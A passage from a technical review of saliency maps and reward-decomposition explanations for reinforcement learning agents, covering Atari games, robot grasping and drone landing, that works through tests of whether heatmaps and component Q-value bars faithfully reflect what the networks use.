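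In the third case, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which led to the claim that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and so avoided them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness across the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues report the same for the maps made by blurring, but the correlations they give are between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so closer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter.

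They then moved the enemies closer or farther away by hand. On the blur maps, the relation was no longer detectable for four enemies and fell to −0.13 for the fifth. This result is a better argument for intervening than the one they make. In ordinary play, a close enemy coincides with other circumstances, such as a particular part of the maze, and moving only the enemy separates its effect from theirs. Judging by the p-values, some enemies had little more than a hundred measurements, so a weak effect could have been missed.

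### Moving the gold and watching its bar

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that when a claim fails this kind of test, it is unclear whether the heatmap was wrong or a person misread a correct one. Component Q-values help because the experimenter can watch the bar showing a component's value as well as the heatmap.

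Suppose we move the gold in the corridor with locked doors one cell further from the agent. The gold arrives one step later, so the correct gold bar for going right falls from 8.1 to 7.29. If the component saliency map gives the signed change in points when the gold is absent, its bright spot should move by one cell and its value there should fall by 0.81. The hazard's bar and map should stay the same.

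One can also remove the gold entirely. The correct gold bar is then 0, and there are four possible results:

| Gold bar without the gold | Gold on the original map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0 | Bright | The map found a real dependence |
| Falls to 0 | Dark | The map missed a real dependence |
| Stays at 8.1 | Bright | The network reacted to the masked patch itself |
| Stays at 8.1 | Dark | The map is right, and the network predicts the gold from something else |

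In the last case, the map is correct but the bar's label would mislead a reader. The same procedure would answer the Breakout question. If an agent had a separate component for the top rows of bricks, a tunnel within reach should raise that component's bar wherever the tunnel is. If the bar rises only for tunnels on one side, the agent has the narrower skill. If it rises for tunnels on both sides but the map is bright on only one, the map is wrong.

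For heatmaps made by painting over objects, removing an object is a weaker test than moving it. If the game draws plain background where the gold used to be, the test image is identical to the one that produced the map, so the test has to agree with the map. Moving the gold produces a new image. An Atari agent usually receives the last four screens together, so either change has to appear in all of them. Otherwise, after a removal, the network receives a sequence in which the gold suddenly vanishes.

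Changing one object can correctly change the bars for other objects too. If the corridor's doors are unlocked and the gold is gone, an agent that has gone right should turn back and leave by the exit. The correct exit bar for going right then rises from 0 to 3.6, and the hazard bar goes from −1.8 to 0, so the gold's pixels should be bright on all three component maps. An experimenter who expected only the gold map to respond would wrongly report two errors. To avoid this, the experimenter has to recalculate the correct bars for the changed game.

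### Randomizing the network

Huber and colleagues compared five ways of making saliency maps, on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the screen and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. For these agents it adds up the squared changes in the Q-values of all actions.
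- RISE covers the screen with many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q-value when it is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the results.
- SARFA looks for changes that affect the chosen action in particular, and gives less weight to those that also shift the balance among the other actions.

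Their first test comes from work on image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). It replaces the weights of the network's output layer with random numbers, then randomizes the next layer as well, and so on until every layer is random. The map is remade after each step. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal along the way.

Huber and colleagues measured the change in three ways, on 1,000 states per game. A rank correlation shows whether the same pixels rank highest in both maps, structural similarity compares the maps in small windows, and the third measure compares the directions of edges. They adjusted the settings until pairs of random maps scored close to zero. They also compared the original map with a sign-flipped copy of each new map and kept the higher of the two similarities, so a map that had only changed sign did not count as different.

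Most methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended much less on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action instead of all actions largely solved the problem. The formula suggests why. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations just before the output layer for the original and blurred screens, and $W$ is the matrix of output weights, the saliency is

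$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W(h - h') \rVert^2$$

For a random $W$, this is on average proportional to $\lVert h-h' \rVert^2$. The map then shows where blurring most changes the network's internal activations, almost regardless of the output layer's weights. With a single action, however, $W$ is a single row of weights, and its direction determines which of those changes affect the output.

LIME scored badly on the edge measure but well on the other two. Its maps consist of patches with hard borders that stay in the same place whatever the network has learned. Huber and colleagues reasonably attribute the bad score to the edge measure itself.

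Passing the test proves little, since a program that drew a new random map each time would also pass. Huber and colleagues use it only to identify methods that don't work at all. For an agent with one output per reward component, a useful addition is to randomize only the weights of the gold output. The gold maps should then change, while the hazard maps should stay exactly the same. If a hazard map changes too, it depends partly on the gold output and doesn't explain the hazard bar alone.

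### Uncovering the screen step by step

The second test measures whether the brightest pixels in the heatmap matter most to the network's output. It starts with a covered screen of 84 × 84 pixels. At each step it uncovers the 84 brightest remaining pixels and records the output, so the whole screen is visible after 84 steps. If the map is right, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues chose this insertion test over a deletion test because deleting pixels is too similar to how these methods make their maps.

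They covered the screen either with black or with random noise. They also recorded two outputs, because a Q-value contains both the value of being in a state and the merit of one action over the others. The second part is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. In the corridor the average Q-value is 5.4, so the advantage of going right is 6.3 − 5.4 = 0.9. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better within each column:

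| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. With noise, both did worse than a random map, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map beat every method on the advantage. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures.

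Both methods had used black to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion Sensitivity to grey, its Q-value result in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 2.98 in the test with noise but fell to 0.32 in the test with black, below the random map. A method seems to do well only when its map and the test damage the image in similar ways, which weakens the test as a measure of what the network normally uses. The methods also had an advantage over the random map, because Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them using the same kind of insertion test.

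The area under the curve needs changing before it can measure a component map. A good map of the hazard bar makes the output fall quickly to −1.8, which gives a small area. For Q-values, Huber and colleagues divided each output by the output for the full screen. Doing the same here would correct the sign, but it fails for bars near zero. A simpler measure is the average error, meaning the bar's distance from its final value averaged over the steps, and lower is better whatever the bar's sign. Suppose the gold bar is 8.1 when the gold is visible and 0 otherwise, and we uncover the corridor's six cells one at a time. A map that ranks the gold first has an average error of 0, and a map that ranks it last has an average error of 6.75.

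### Explaining the choice and explaining the value

Ms. Pac-Man's displayed score shows why the two outputs need different maps. The other methods often highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined did. The score helps to estimate how good the current state is, but a player doesn't need it to decide which way to turn. We can't assume that every agent ignores the score when choosing a move, though, because a false score made the Amidar agent play worse.

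As in the strategy game, a feature that changes every action's Q-value by the same amount should be bright on a heatmap of the Q-value and dark on a heatmap that explains the agent's choice of action.

Each component has its own advantage, and these add up as well. For going right in the corridor:

| | Gold | Hazard | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component Q-value | 8.1 | −1.8 | 0 | 6.3 |
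| Average over both actions | 4.05 | −0.9 | 2.25 | 5.4 |
| Advantage | 4.05 | −0.9 | −2.25 | 0.9 |

The exit bar for going right is 0 with or without the exit, so its saliency map is correctly dark over the exit. But going right means giving up the exit, which counts against that action, so a map of the exit component's advantage should be bright there. Anderson and colleagues made the first kind of map for their strategy game. These maps show what the agent expects after an action, but can leave out why it preferred that action to another.

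SARFA is an inconvenient replacement if the explanation has to stay additive. Subtracting the average keeps the sum intact, but SARFA converts the Q-values into probabilities with a nonlinear formula, so its scores for the separate components would not generally add up to its score for the total.

### A network trained to draw the map

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network, VisionMask, to produce a saliency map for each action. The agent should choose the same action when it receives only the highlighted pixels, and have no preference among actions when it receives only the rest. Another training term keeps the highlighted area small.

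VisionMask was tested on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, a driving simulator and the 3D shooter VizDoom. Given the masked screen, the agent chose its original action 95.9% of the time in Super Mario Bros and 99.6% in Seaquest, compared with 16.9% and 44.6% for the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. VisionMask also had the best insertion and deletion results in every environment, except for deletion in Super Mario Bros, where RISE did better. Some margins were tiny, such as 25.8 against 25.6 for insertion in the driving simulator.

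The first of these tests is almost the same as the training goal. VisionMask's success on new screens shows that it learned to find pixels that make the agent repeat its action. Those pixels may not be the ones that led to the original action, since a different part of the screen might trigger the same action on its own. The training also uses the maps for rejected actions to steer the agent away from its original choice on the same screen.

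What covers the hidden area matters here too. In Super Mario Bros, filling it with black instead of the background colour worsened the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved the deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8.

Zuo and colleagues also removed whole objects that VisionMask had highlighted. Without a piranha plant in front of it, the Mario agent jumped right instead of moving left. An agent in the racing game Enduro accelerated when the car ahead was gone, and the Seaquest agent stopped firing when the shark behind it was gone. These are individual examples with no success rate, but they are closer to a real test because the game could plausibly produce those screens.

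One could train a similar map for a component by requiring the gold bar to keep its value when only the highlighted pixels are visible. The test should then use an intervention that the training did not, such as moving the gold.

### Screens the network has never received

Any of these tests can fail because the altered image is strange. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that tells camels from cows. Painting the sky a uniform colour may change its answer drastically, even if the sky played no part in the original decision, and the paper attributes this to the unfamiliar image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects more strongly, calling the network's behaviour on such images extrapolation rather than interpretation. The results with noise in Ms. Pac-Man are consistent with this, as is a finding in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric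 for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) that the usual pixel changes often fail to separate valid maps from random ones.

Checking the reward bars can catch some misleading images but may miss others. If covering part of the corridor makes the hazard bar positive or raises the gold bar above 10, the network has predicted something impossible, and the experimenter should discard that image.

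One reply is to retrain the network so that the altered images are familiar. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a method by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that removes the supposedly important pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result. If the new network does badly, the missing pixels carried information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) warns that a retrained network may get the answer from traces of the alteration. A more basic problem for agents is that retraining produces a new agent, with its own policy and therefore its own bars, so the test no longer concerns the agent being explained.

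Another response is to fill the gap with realistic content from an image generator. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the generator then needs checking too. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds that a filled-in image can look plausible to people and still differ from anything in the real data.

Games offer a better option because the game itself can draw the altered screen. The screen is then valid, though it may still be unfamiliar to the agent. No normal game of Amidar starts with 3,000 points and counts down, so the agent may have played badly partly because the number was odd. A good control is to make an equally strange change to something that is dark on the heatmap. If the agent plays just as badly after that change, the heatmap doesn't explain the drop in play.

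### Recoloured bricks and a second ball

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call an object's share of the total saliency its attention, and they tracked these shares through training. Their main method for computing saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

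In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns. The bricks had about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, another actor-critic method. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

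This is good evidence that the maps reflected a real difference between the agents, because the new brick colour was equally unfamiliar to all of them but harmed only those whose maps were bright over the bricks. The store of past experience that DQN trains on was part of the cause. With a much smaller store, the bricks' share fell to about 25%, and the agents coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

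In a second experiment, which comes close to reward decomposition, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with two balls. The agent gains 1 point when the first ball gets past the opponent and loses 1 when it misses that ball. In one variant the second ball carries no reward, and in another the agent gains 1 point each time it hits the second ball and loses 1 when it misses. Across 50 agents per variant, most of the saliency on the balls was on the first ball in the first variant and on the second ball in the other. When 20 trained agents per variant had to choose between the balls in 100 trials, they mostly went for the ball with more saliency.

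In the first variant, the heatmaps still showed some saliency on the worthless ball, and the agents sometimes played it. Beylier and colleagues interpret this as an unintended strategy, but the agents may simply have confused the two balls. One is nearly white and the other is yellow, but the agents receive grey images. By the usual conversion formula, the balls have a brightness of 236 and 226 out of 255. They also bounce in the same way in this variant. Given their similar brightness, it isn't surprising that swapping the colours made no difference.

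A reward breakdown could test whether the agent confuses the two balls. With one component for each ball, the correct bar for the worthless ball is always 0. If the agent confuses them, moving the worthless ball should change the first ball's bar, and the component saliency map for that bar should be bright over both balls. The shares alone can't show this, because they combine everything the network uses the worthless ball for.

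### A game console with no hidden parts

In all these experiments, the agent's network is the unknown part. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, removed the remaining uncertainty about the game. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software in two programming languages. On all 64 games tested, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel. Both are also differentiable, so one can calculate a slope for how the screen depends on the joystick or on a byte of memory.

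In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon across the screen. But the ordinary slope of the screen image with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitely small push doesn't change it. A heatmap based on this slope would wrongly show no connection. When Maier and colleagues smoothed the position, the slope for pushing right was entirely on the cannon. They could tell which answer was correct because they know how the console works.

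Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the agent. The emulator shows how the game turns its memory into a screen, and how an action leads to the next state and a reward. A trained network chooses the action from the screen, and its available weights don't directly show which parts of the screen it relies on. QR-DQN and PPO reached similar scores in Breakout, but new brick colours ruined the performance of only one of them, even though a perfect model of the game would have been the same for both. Maier and colleagues say that their slopes explain the machine and not a policy, and they did not study a trained agent.

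The emulator could still help to check reward bars. An experimenter could trace each point back to the events in memory that produced it, start the agent from any state and count what it collects for each component. These counts would give the correct bars for the agent's own policy. One of the two versions runs about 3 million game steps per second on a single graphics card, which is fast enough to do this for thousands of altered screens. Checking whether a component saliency map is faithful would still require changing the network's input and watching the bar.

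## Robot grasping and drone landing: heatmaps made of action values

A component saliency map and a reward bar come from different calculations, so one can be wrong while the other is right. In the Q-maps of Lu and colleagues, each pixel is an action and a reward bar is the value of one pixel, so the heatmap and the bars always agree, even if the network has learned nothing. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the values are accurate.

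### One map for each reward component

Lu and colleagues treat a complete attempt to grasp or land at one place as a single action. They argue that smaller movements are ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of a robot's gripper, "move left" could begin a grasp at any of them. Earlier robotics work had also used Q-maps. The robot in *Fast-Learning Grasping and Pre-Grasping via Clutter Quantization and Q-map Masking* (2021), for example, predicts a Q-value for every pixel at each of 16 gripper angles. Lu and colleagues added a separate map for each reward component.

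In the grasping task, a simulated robot arm with a suction cup faces a table with seven or more cubes and bowls in random colours. It receives a 320 × 160 pixel overhead image with colour and depth. It must pick up only the cubes, in a fixed colour order. The shape component gives 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour component rises from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple. Orange gives 0.2, so if the steps are even, red gives 0, blue 0.8 and purple 1.

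In the landing task, a simulated drone chooses a spot in an 84 × 84 image of a landscape made of blocks. It gets a reward of 1 if the surface slopes by no more than 5 degrees and another 1 if the surface isn't grey.

Each component has its own network. Lu and colleagues train the networks by decomposed Q-learning, so every target uses the same next action, the pixel with the highest total over all the maps. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same group's later work on masks, also chooses the action with the highest total.

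However, an earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, and the revision of November 2023 gives no value for it. With $\gamma = 0$, the shared next action has no effect, and each network just learns to predict the immediate reward for acting at a pixel. This makes the maps unusually easy to check, since a single attempt at a pixel shows its reward. But the bars can't reflect later consequences, such as one grasp clearing the way for another.

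### Reading the bars at three pixels

For each scene, Lu and colleagues draw bars for three pixels. "Selected" has the highest total and is where the robot acts. A is the highest pixel on the colour map, and B is the highest on the shape map. One of their examples has these values, with the differences in the last two rows:

| Pixel | Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
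| A | Blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B | Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Selected minus A | | −0.020 | +0.090 | +0.070 |
| Selected minus B | | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

The arithmetic is right. Selected beats A because its 0.090 advantage in shape outweighs its 0.020 disadvantage in colour. It beats B because its higher value for colour outweighs its lower value for shape.

A copying error in one sign would reverse the first explanation. If the shape difference between Selected and A were copied as −0.090, Selected would appear worse in both respects, by 0.110 in total, and the pixel that the robot rejected would seem the better choice. Adding up the differences exposes the error, because their sum must equal the gap of 0.070 between the totals. This check matters because Lu and colleagues paste the values and differences into a prompt for ChatGPT, which then answers questions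 about the robot's choice. In the printed dialogue, ChatGPT correctly explains the preference for Selected over B by colour. But it receives only a description of the scene in words and numbers, so a fluent answer is not evidence that the numbers are accurate.

The comparison with A shows that a faithful explanation can still mislead. The shape values determine which of the two pixels the robot chooses, so "chosen due to its shape" correctly describes its calculation. But both pixels are on blue cubes, so a person who looked for a difference in shape would find none. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could choose any of the objects that have identical properties, and they accept its pick.

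The values also look inaccurate. Picking up a blue cube gives 1 for shape and 0.8 for colour. The chance of a failed grasp lowers both expected rewards by the same proportion, so the colour bar for a blue cube should be 0.8 times its shape bar. That would be 0.413 for Selected, not 0.557, and 0.341 for A, not 0.577. A discount factor above 0 wouldn't explain the mismatch if the robot went on to pick up cubes, because no cube gives more for colour than for shape. The values could be right if grasps at these pixels often lifted a neighbouring bowl by mistake, but more likely at least one of the networks is wrong.

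Lu and colleagues also say that the largest component of the chosen action contributes most. But that component may make no difference to the choice. If there were only red and blue cubes on the table, the correct bars for a blue cube would be 1 for shape and 0.8 for colour. Shape would count as the main contribution, although all the objects are cubes and the choice depends only on colour.

Another scene gives better support. The robot picks a blue cube over a purple bowl and a green cube. According to the bars, the bowl loses on shape and the green cube loses on colour. This matches the task's rules, which give correct totals of 1.8 for the blue cube, 1.6 for the green cube and 1 for the bowl. This is a small but real check, because anyone can see the objects' shapes and colours without consulting the network.

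Lu and colleagues call their explanations easy for people to understand, but their experiments involved no human participants. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, calls an earlier method's heatmaps of Q-values for each subtask hard to interpret and notes that nobody has evaluated them with end users either.

### Success at the task as evidence

To test the robots, Lu and colleagues counted how often the chosen pixel offered the highest possible reward. In grasping, the agent with decomposed rewards chose correctly 90.93% of the time, compared with 87.64% for an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. In landing, both agents scored 90%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agents have learned their tasks well enough for explanations of their behaviour to be "reliable to a certain extent".

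The 90% landing success rate comes from only ten test runs with one landing each, so it means nine successes. An agent with a true success rate anywhere between about 55% and nearly 100% could plausibly get this result. The paper prints the spread as ±0.09%, which is far too small for ten landings that each either succeed or fail. The 0.09 is most likely a fraction, meaning 9 percentage points.

If the grasping figures use the same notation, their spreads are 6.6 and 5.9 points. Even if these are standard deviations over the ten runs, two equally good methods would differ by 3.3 points or more about a quarter of the time. The results therefore don't show that reward decomposition improves grasping, though they give no sign that it harms it.

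The published scoring rules also have a gap. A purple bowl gets 1 for colour and 0 for shape, and a red cube gets 0 for colour and 1 for shape. If only these two objects were left, grasping the bowl would count as correct, although the robot is supposed to take only cubes.

The robot picks the pixel with the highest sum, so the bars describe its calculation equally well whether it succeeds or fails. Task success therefore has no bearing on whether the bars are faithful, but it is some evidence that they are accurate. Each map learns from only one component, and the robot acts on the sum of the maps. If the drone's flatness map were useless, the drone would often land on coloured slopes. Frequent success thus gives some support to the idea that both maps contain useful information about the best places. The evidence would be stronger if Lu and colleagues had reported how often a randomly chosen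 pixel, or the colour map alone, would have succeeded.

But success tests only the ranking of the totals, and only at the top. The table below shows an invented drone whose two components are swapped wherever a spot has just one of the desired properties:

| Landing spot | Correct flatness and colour | Learned flatness and colour | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and coloured | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
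| Flat and grey | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Sloping and coloured | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

This drone would land perfectly whenever a flat, coloured spot was in view, and its totals would be exactly right. But the bars would wrongly attribute its rejection of a flat grey roof to slope. Separate training makes such a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors can go unnoticed in the same way. The ordinary Q-learning agent landed just as often without any component values, so successful landings don't show that the component values are correct.

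A known theorem might seem to support the inference from success to accuracy, but it runs in the opposite direction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a result that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If every estimated state value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal one, a policy that is greedy with respect to those estimates loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

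Accurate values guarantee good choices, within limits, but an agent can also choose well with inaccurate values. For example, adding 5 to every pixel of the shape map would make all its bars absurd without changing any grasp.

Experiments with other agents have found this problem in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared the values that DQN agents predicted in Atari games with the discounted rewards they then collected. The predictions were consistently, and sometimes vastly, too high. Double DQN reduces this error by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another, usually an older copy. Lu and colleagues give a training formula of this kind. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimates. Training two Q-functions reduced the overestimation further, and the resulting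 agents beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games. The grasping and landing robots avoid this particular problem if their discount factor really is 0, because their training targets then contain no predicted future rewards.

In a simple balancing task, too, networks with more accurate Q-values did not reliably perform better. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2025) calculated true Q-values for cart-pole by simulation and repeatedly trained 100 networks on the same values, changing only the random starting weights. The resulting policies varied widely in quality, and neither training error nor validation error correlated with how well they balanced the pole. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the true Q-values between almost identical pole angles, which the networks smooth over. The task counts rewards far into the future, with a discount factor of 0.99,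 so the result doesn't transfer directly to one-step grasping. But the correct grasping maps also have sudden jumps, for example where a cube touches a bowl, and a network that smooths these over could give wrong bars near the edges.

### Checking every pixel

The most direct test compares each component map with the reward the robot would receive at every pixel. For landing, this needs no flights, because the simulator contains the slope and colour of every surface. A short program could calculate both correct maps for all 7,056 pixels. The flatness map should be close to 1 on flat surfaces and close to 0 on slopes, whatever their colour. This test would reveal that the invented drone's components are swapped. Lu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

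Grasping takes more work to check, because the suction cup may fail to lift an object. *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models* (2022) describes the ideal reference for a grasping heatmap as a physics simulation of a grasp at every pixel and every angle. The usual substitute marks the middle third of hand-labelled rectangles as good places to grasp, which can put the best scores away from the object's centre. Lu and colleagues already had a simulator. One image has 51,200 pixels, but simulating grasps at a few hundred pixels from each kind of surface would be enough to find large errors.

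Each map needs separate average scores for cubes, bowls, edges and bare table. Most of the image is probably bare table, where the correct value is 0 for both components, so a map that was dark everywhere would score nearly perfectly on average even though it was wrong about every cube.

Pixels that the robot would never choose are especially informative. Each attempt trains the networks on the reward at only one pixel, so the values at pixels the robot seldom tries depend mostly on generalization from other pixels. The three pixels with bars are also a biased sample, because each has the highest of the 51,200 predictions on its map, and picking the maximum favours pixels where the network overestimates the value.

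*Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2018) provides a precedent for testing a whole map. Its heatmaps are also called Q-maps, but each pixel is a destination and its value shows how many steps away that destination is. Pardo and colleagues tested their networks on 10 new mazes from all 1,075 possible starting positions, and checked the recommended first step towards every reachable destination. Their best network was right for 99% of these pairs of start and destination. Another network had learned to predict high values near the agent that faded smoothly with distance and ignored the walls. Such a map looks sensible and gives good directions in open space, so it could pass a casual inspection. The tests scored the recommended steps, not the values themselves, so a test of reward bars would also have to compare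 the amounts.

The test scenes should include difficult arrangements of objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Pushing and Picking in Cluttered Environment* (2023) describes a similar heatmap for a suction cup, with confidence scores in place of Q-values. That heatmap tends to mark unsuitable spots as good when objects are crowded together, cover one another or lie at an angle. Testing a robot only on well-separated cubes could therefore miss bars that are accurate for those cubes but misleading for a pile.

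Even a map with the correct value at every pixel doesn't show which property the network responds to. The grasping task is a good place to test this because it assigns shapes and colours at random. An experimenter could recolour a red cube purple in the simulator and change nothing else. With a reliable grasp, the colour bar at that pixel should rise from about 0 to about 1, and the shape bar should stay the same. In the printed example, the shape values are 0.745 for the red cube and 0.516 and 0.426 at the two pixels on blue cubes. The difference could come from the cubes' positions on the table, or the shape network could be reacting to colour.

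Finding which parts of the image affect a bar would require a component saliency map for the Q-value of a single pixel. The shape value for a grasp at the centre of a cube should depend mainly on that cube and on anything close enough to obstruct the suction cup. If the map instead highlighted a distant bowl, one could test whether the value really depended on the bowl by moving it and recomputing the bar.

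## Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man: heatmaps tested against known causes of reward

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2024 by the group behind the grasping and landing robots, studies component saliency maps in two Atari games, Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man. The rules of these games fix what earns each kind of reward, so a heatmap can be compared with the real cause. But a saliency map is supposed to show what changes a number inside the network, and a network can predict a reward from something that doesn't cause it.

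### Heat on the scoreboard

In Gopher, the agent is a farmer who guards carrots against a tunnelling gopher. The researchers split the reward into two components, "gopher" (0.8 for hitting the gopher) and "ground" (0.15 for filling a hole). They trained one agent with ordinary reward decomposition and another that also predicts the immediate reward for each component. The extra prediction lowered the second agent's performance by 7.62%. They then made saliency maps for a moment when the farmer filled a hole.

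The map for the ground Q-value was bright over the scoreboard, while the map for the predicted ground reward was bright over the farmer's body and the leftmost part of the ground. The researchers call the Q-value map a causal fallacy, because filling the hole changes the score, not the reverse. They suggest that a Q-value compresses rewards from many time steps into one number, which may distort the causal structure. They conclude that maps of predicted rewards are more informative about what the agent is currently doing.

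The evidence for this is a few example screens, and the two maps seem to come from two separately trained agents. The Q-value map may also be right. If the network receives the screen before the reward arrives, as the paper's formula implies, the score can't yet include the 0.15 for this hole. It shows earlier rewards, which can help predict later ones. If the digits have just changed, the farmer has probably just filled a hole or hit the gopher, so the next reward may not come soon. A high score also means the game has been going on for a while.

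Other networks do use the score. Atrey and colleagues found that a false score made their Amidar agent play worse. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the immediate reward from Atari screens. The heatmaps were brightest over the ball in Breakout and over the score in Seaquest. Seaquest's score display changes when the reward arrives, but Breakout's changes one step later, so only the Seaquest network could read the reward from the display. Removing the score left the Breakout predictions correct and made the Seaquest predictions much noisier, so the heatmaps were right in both games. The Gopher network can't use the score in quite the same way, since it has to predict rewards that haven't arrived yet.

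Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and deliberately added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. In all three games tested, the saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups. So heat at the edge of the screen, far from the action, can mark pixels the agent actually uses.

### How Grad-CAM can misplace heat

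The researchers made their Gopher maps with Grad-CAM, which Towers and colleagues also used for Breakout. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for networks whose early layers produce feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. For a component Q-value $Q_c$, the method computes

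$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells. The slope in the first formula measures how much the Q-value would rise if the pattern got slightly stronger in that cell. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over the whole grid to get one weight per pattern, adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative results to zero and stretches the grid over the image.

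Grad-CAM sets negative results to zero, which is a problem for any component that consists of penalties. In the corridor, the hazard lowers the hazard bar, so Grad-CAM would tend to leave the hazard black even if the network detected it perfectly. One would have to explain $-Q_c$ instead. This matters less in Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards are never negative.

The averaging is a problem in any game. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that it can put heat on places the network did not use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single pattern such as "sharp edge" appears on both the scoreboard and the ground, but the network uses it only on the ground:

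| | Scoreboard | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the pattern | 4 | 1 |
| Slope of the Q-value | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (strength × average slope) | 4 | 1 |
| HiResCAM (strength × slope in that cell) | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM makes the scoreboard four times as bright as the ground, although the scoreboard doesn't affect the network's output. Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which keeps the gradient at each location separate.

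Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the error on an image classifier they had built so that the bottom 24% of every picture could not affect its output. They used two sets of 100 images that had one animal in the part the classifier used and another of the same kind in the unused part. The unused part had about 22% of the strength of the whole Grad-CAM map, measured as the root of the summed squares. The correct figure is 0, and an evenly bright map would score 49%. Grad-CAM had earlier passed the test of randomizing a network's weights, so passing that test doesn't rule out this error.

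Misplaced heat is therefore a serious possibility in Gopher, but not the obvious explanation. In the classifier experiment, most of the heat was, on average, in the part of the image the network could use, whereas the heat in the Gopher map was concentrated on the scoreboard.

Remaking the Gopher map with HiResCAM would be an easy first check, but HiResCAM's guarantee covers only networks with a single fully connected layer after the feature maps, and a standard DQN has two. HiResCAM can also leave out too much. In the classifier experiment, it blacked out 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture could not affect the network's output.

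### Replacing the digits

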